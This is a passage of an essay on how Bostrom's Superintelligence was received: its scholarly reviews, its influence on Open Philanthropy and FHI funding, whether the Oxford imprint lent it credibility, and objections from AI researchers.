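Several journals reviewed the book as serious scholarship. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in *Futures*, Brundage (2015) credited Bostrom with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the future risks of AI for now. He thought Bostrom had raised the standard of a literature that had previously consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

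Brundage did not think Bostrom had settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so one project is unlikely to improve far faster than the rest of the world. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might stop machines from becoming vastly cleverer than people. Brundage found the policy chapters abstract. Bostrom wants society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gives little guidance on which are which or how to do it. Brundage became a research fellow at FHI in 2016, so he was probably a sympathetic reader, though two anonymous referees assessed his review.

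Thorn called the book "a systematic and scholarly study" in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, his review for the journal *Minds and Machines*. He and a colleague planned to teach a philosophy course from it. His main criticism concerns how a machine should form beliefs. Bostrom thinks this may be easier to solve than giving the machine good goals, because reasoners with modestly different starting assumptions will reach the same conclusions if they see enough evidence. Thorn replied that someone still has to specify what counts as evidence. If he is right, the control problem is harder than Bostrom thought, so the criticism supports the book's warning.

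Sheldon Richmond, in *Philosophy*, took the book's main message to be that moral philosophy has failed, because philosophers have never agreed on which values are ultimate and so can't say what goals people should give a very clever machine. The book also received attention in a technical journal, the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which published Thomas's review, *In Defense of Philosophy* (2015).

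The best example of a scholar citing the book to make worries about AI seem respectable is Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). Petersen begins by admitting that human extinction by evil robots is "standard fare for outlandish science fiction", then cites Bostrom's book for a version "worth taking very seriously". But he goes straight on to summarise Bostrom's argument, and he may have trusted the argument or its author more than the publisher.

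None of this evidence isolates the effect of OUP's name. Brundage and Thorn mention the press only in the bibliographic details of their reviews, but reviewers rarely discuss publishers. Library holdings wouldn't show that effect either, because libraries also buy bestsellers.

The imprint seems to have mattered less to AI researchers. Sandberg writes that many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's staff responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. The staff would have had less need to do that if a book from OUP had been enough to convince these researchers. It doesn't seem to have won over Bostrom's own colleagues either. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. A former assistant director of FHI said that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals.

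The book reached people who work on policy. Joshi (2016), in *Book Review*, reviewed it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In October 2017 Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI. The University of Oxford links his evidence, and a written submission from his Future of Humanity Institute, to the committee's recommendations for more doctoral places and for making researchers consider how others might misuse their work. Neither recommendation is about superintelligence. The committee would probably have invited him as the director of an Oxford institute, whoever had published his book.

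### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

The clearest account of the book changing someone's mind comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He could follow them, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. His best guess at the counterargument was that advanced AI would be a tool that supplies information rather than an agent that pursues goals.

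Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) lists the reception of *Superintelligence* among several reasons for giving up his earlier view. He calls the book's publication and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update" in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools.

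He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying "without much success", though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book.

This is the closest the story comes to an experiment, because much the same argument that had failed when a small non-profit made it succeeded when an Oxford professor made it in a book from OUP. But Bostrom's version was also better, and he published it at a better time. Karnofsky never mentions the publisher when he explains the change. He presumably knew who was publishing the book when he expected it to fail, so he can't have thought the Oxford imprint would be enough. If the imprint influenced him, it probably did so indirectly, by helping the book get the reception that impressed him.

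The organisation's reading advice also suggests that it cared little about who published a work. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one risk, without endorsing everything in it. For readers who wanted something shorter, it suggested two "highly informal" posts by the blogger Tim Urban.

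Funding followed, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy towards FLI's first round of research grants, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The next year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy and a larger "bet" than its other causes. According to the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to the subject by the end of 2020.

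### FHI's funding after the book

Some of this money went to Bostrom's institute. By Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors gave FHI a little over £4 million in total from 2006 to 2016. He writes that funding "increased substantially" after the book's success. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

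The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI left a large part of it unspent because the faculty was slow to hire and later froze hiring.

The timing fits the idea that the book brought in money, but doesn't prove it. Elon Musk, FLI's main donor, was already worried about AI. Open Philanthropy told Oxford that Bostrom's article on "astronomical waste", published in an academic journal in 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence*, had been an important early influence. He argued there that the future could contain so many people that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up progress.

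There is no evidence that OUP's name affected the European Research Council's decision to award its grant, which was for work on uncertainty and precaution. Because the council supports academic research, it is the funder most likely to have cared about a university press.

### Other reasons people took the book seriously

Bostrom's job is the explanation hardest to separate from OUP, because both put "Oxford" next to his name. Writers usually mentioned the job. Khatchadourian refers to his Oxford appointment in the first sentence of the profile. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls him an "Oxford University philosopher" and admires his erudition. Even *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a critical response by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), introduces him as an "Oxford philosopher". Despite the difference in publisher, Goertzel discusses Bostrom's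 book alongside *From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts that MIRI published as an e-book.

Bostrom's Oxford professorship probably mattered more than the imprint. If OUP had turned the book down, he would still have held that post, and these writers could have described him in the same way.

Famous admirers also helped, and the scientists among them may have done more than Musk or Gates to make the subject respectable. Khatchadourian thought other research institutes had added a "gloss of respectability" to Bostrom's ideas by 2015. He cited Martin Rees as an example of the new kind of supporter, with credentials the old Extropians lacked. Rees already knew Bostrom's work, so he hardly needed OUP's endorsement of it.

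AI itself had also progressed in the years before the book, with rapid advances in deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn patterns from huge amounts of data. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that could write captions for photographs. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his colleagues had seen progress they didn't expect.

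When leading AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009 to discuss the long-term future, most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, recalled the mood as "it's all academic". Researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting were much more receptive. Between the two meetings, deep learning had arrived and *Superintelligence* had been published. Karnofsky partly credits deep learning for his own change of mind, because it made agents look easier to build than he had thought and AI systems look harder to understand.

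Some people may simply have found the argument good. Brundage and Thorn worked through it and accepted its main point while disputing parts of it. Readers who do that have little need for a publisher's guarantee. The imprint could still have led busy academics to open the book, which is probably how it helped most.

### Comparisons with other books

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013 from Thomas Dunne Books, a commercial publisher. Musk had recommended it too, but it never gained the same standing among academics as *Superintelligence*. Brundage counts it among the journalistic books that Bostrom had surpassed. This is weak evidence that OUP's name made the difference, because Barrat was a documentary film-maker writing for general readers, while Bostrom was a professor who had worked on the subject for years.

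Bostrom's next big book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would live for if machines could do everything better. He published it with Ideapress, a small commercial house, but *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a leading venue for reviews of academic philosophy, still covered it. The reviewer begins *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) by saying that Bostrom is "perhaps best known" for *Superintelligence*. So by 2024 he could get a scholarly review without a university press, though this is weak evidence that he could have done so in 2014, when he was much less famous.

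Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Little, Brown, a trade publisher, in 2025. Neither had a university post, and their title is far blunter than anything in *Superintelligence*, yet the book became a bestseller. A warning about superintelligence can therefore now reach a large public without academic backing. But Yudkowsky and Soares wrote after the release of ChatGPT, for readers who had been hearing about the danger for a decade, partly because of Bostrom.

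These four books differ in author, subject, style and date as well as publisher, so comparing them can't show how much the imprint mattered. A test would need many similar books, some from university presses and some from commercial houses, or the same book published both ways at the same time. The translations of *Superintelligence* come closest to such a test, but their readers could still see that Bostrom worked at Oxford.

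### Did the prestige mislead people?

Oxford's name may have made speculation look like settled scholarship. The University of Oxford employed Bostrom and owned the publisher, and it later cited the book as evidence of its own influence. A reader who saw "Oxford" on the cover and in the author's biography might have thought that two separate institutions were vouching for the book.

The usual defence is that review certifies a book as serious, not as true. This is a good answer for academics, who know how university presses work, but less so for general readers, most of whom have never heard of the Delegates who approve OUP's books. General readers also can't check how critical the reviewers were, because no reports on the book are public.

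Still, there is little sign that people took the matter as settled. Karnofsky's organisation said it did not endorse all of Bostrom's arguments. More than a year after publication, Khatchadourian wrote that the dispute had mostly happened on blogs and in the popular press. One reader quoted by the University of Oxford wanted to change careers to work on the control problem, but only "if this book is correct". The university employed Bostrom and its press published the book, which weakened the book's claim to independent approval. But I.J. Good's argument had been around since 1965, and critics were free to attack it regardless of who published the book.

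### The objections of AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". His more serious objection was that the problem was too remote to work on productively, though he agreed that researchers would one day have to face the philosophical questions. He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years.

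Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, objected to treating AI risk as a debate at all. He thought people were using technology to express a religious belief about the end of the world. This might explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

Russell answered the point about time with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that breakthroughs can come overnight and that companies were spending billions to achieve them in AI. He added that nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described weren't real. The story is a good reply to anyone certain that AI is far away, though it doesn't show that AI is close. Russell's point about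 proof is weaker, because the people making an alarming claim should bear most of the burden of proof.

Etzioni's ten years ended in 2025, and his objection now looks weak. Sandberg wrote in 2024 that the progress of the 2020s had partly vindicated FHI's early interest in AI, and that forecasts in surveys of researchers had been getting shorter. Some people still say that real AI hasn't arrived. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, distinguishes "true Artificial Intelligence" from "the LLM crap we have now", meaning large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which is much too dismissive of what these models can do in 2026. But Eden doesn't conclude that the danger can wait. He writes that if he invented time travel, he would first go back and give everyone a copy of *Superintelligence*.

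### The book's reputation since 2024

Other recent writers, including some who disagree with the book, treat it as important. A reviewer for BJGP Life, a website connected with a journal for family doctors, calls it a warning rather than science fiction. The 2024 Quillette article *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* credits it more than any other book with moving concerns about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

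The same article rejects much of Bostrom's reasoning, mainly on the grounds that he treats machines too much like people. It argues that programs have no desires and that a machine without feelings can't really value anything. Yet it concedes that a machine without feelings could in theory wipe out humanity by single-mindedly pursuing a goal, which is Bostrom's actual argument. It then doubts that such a machine could make genuine creative discoveries, an objection that now looks weaker. The article credits the book itself with changing the debate and never mentions OUP.
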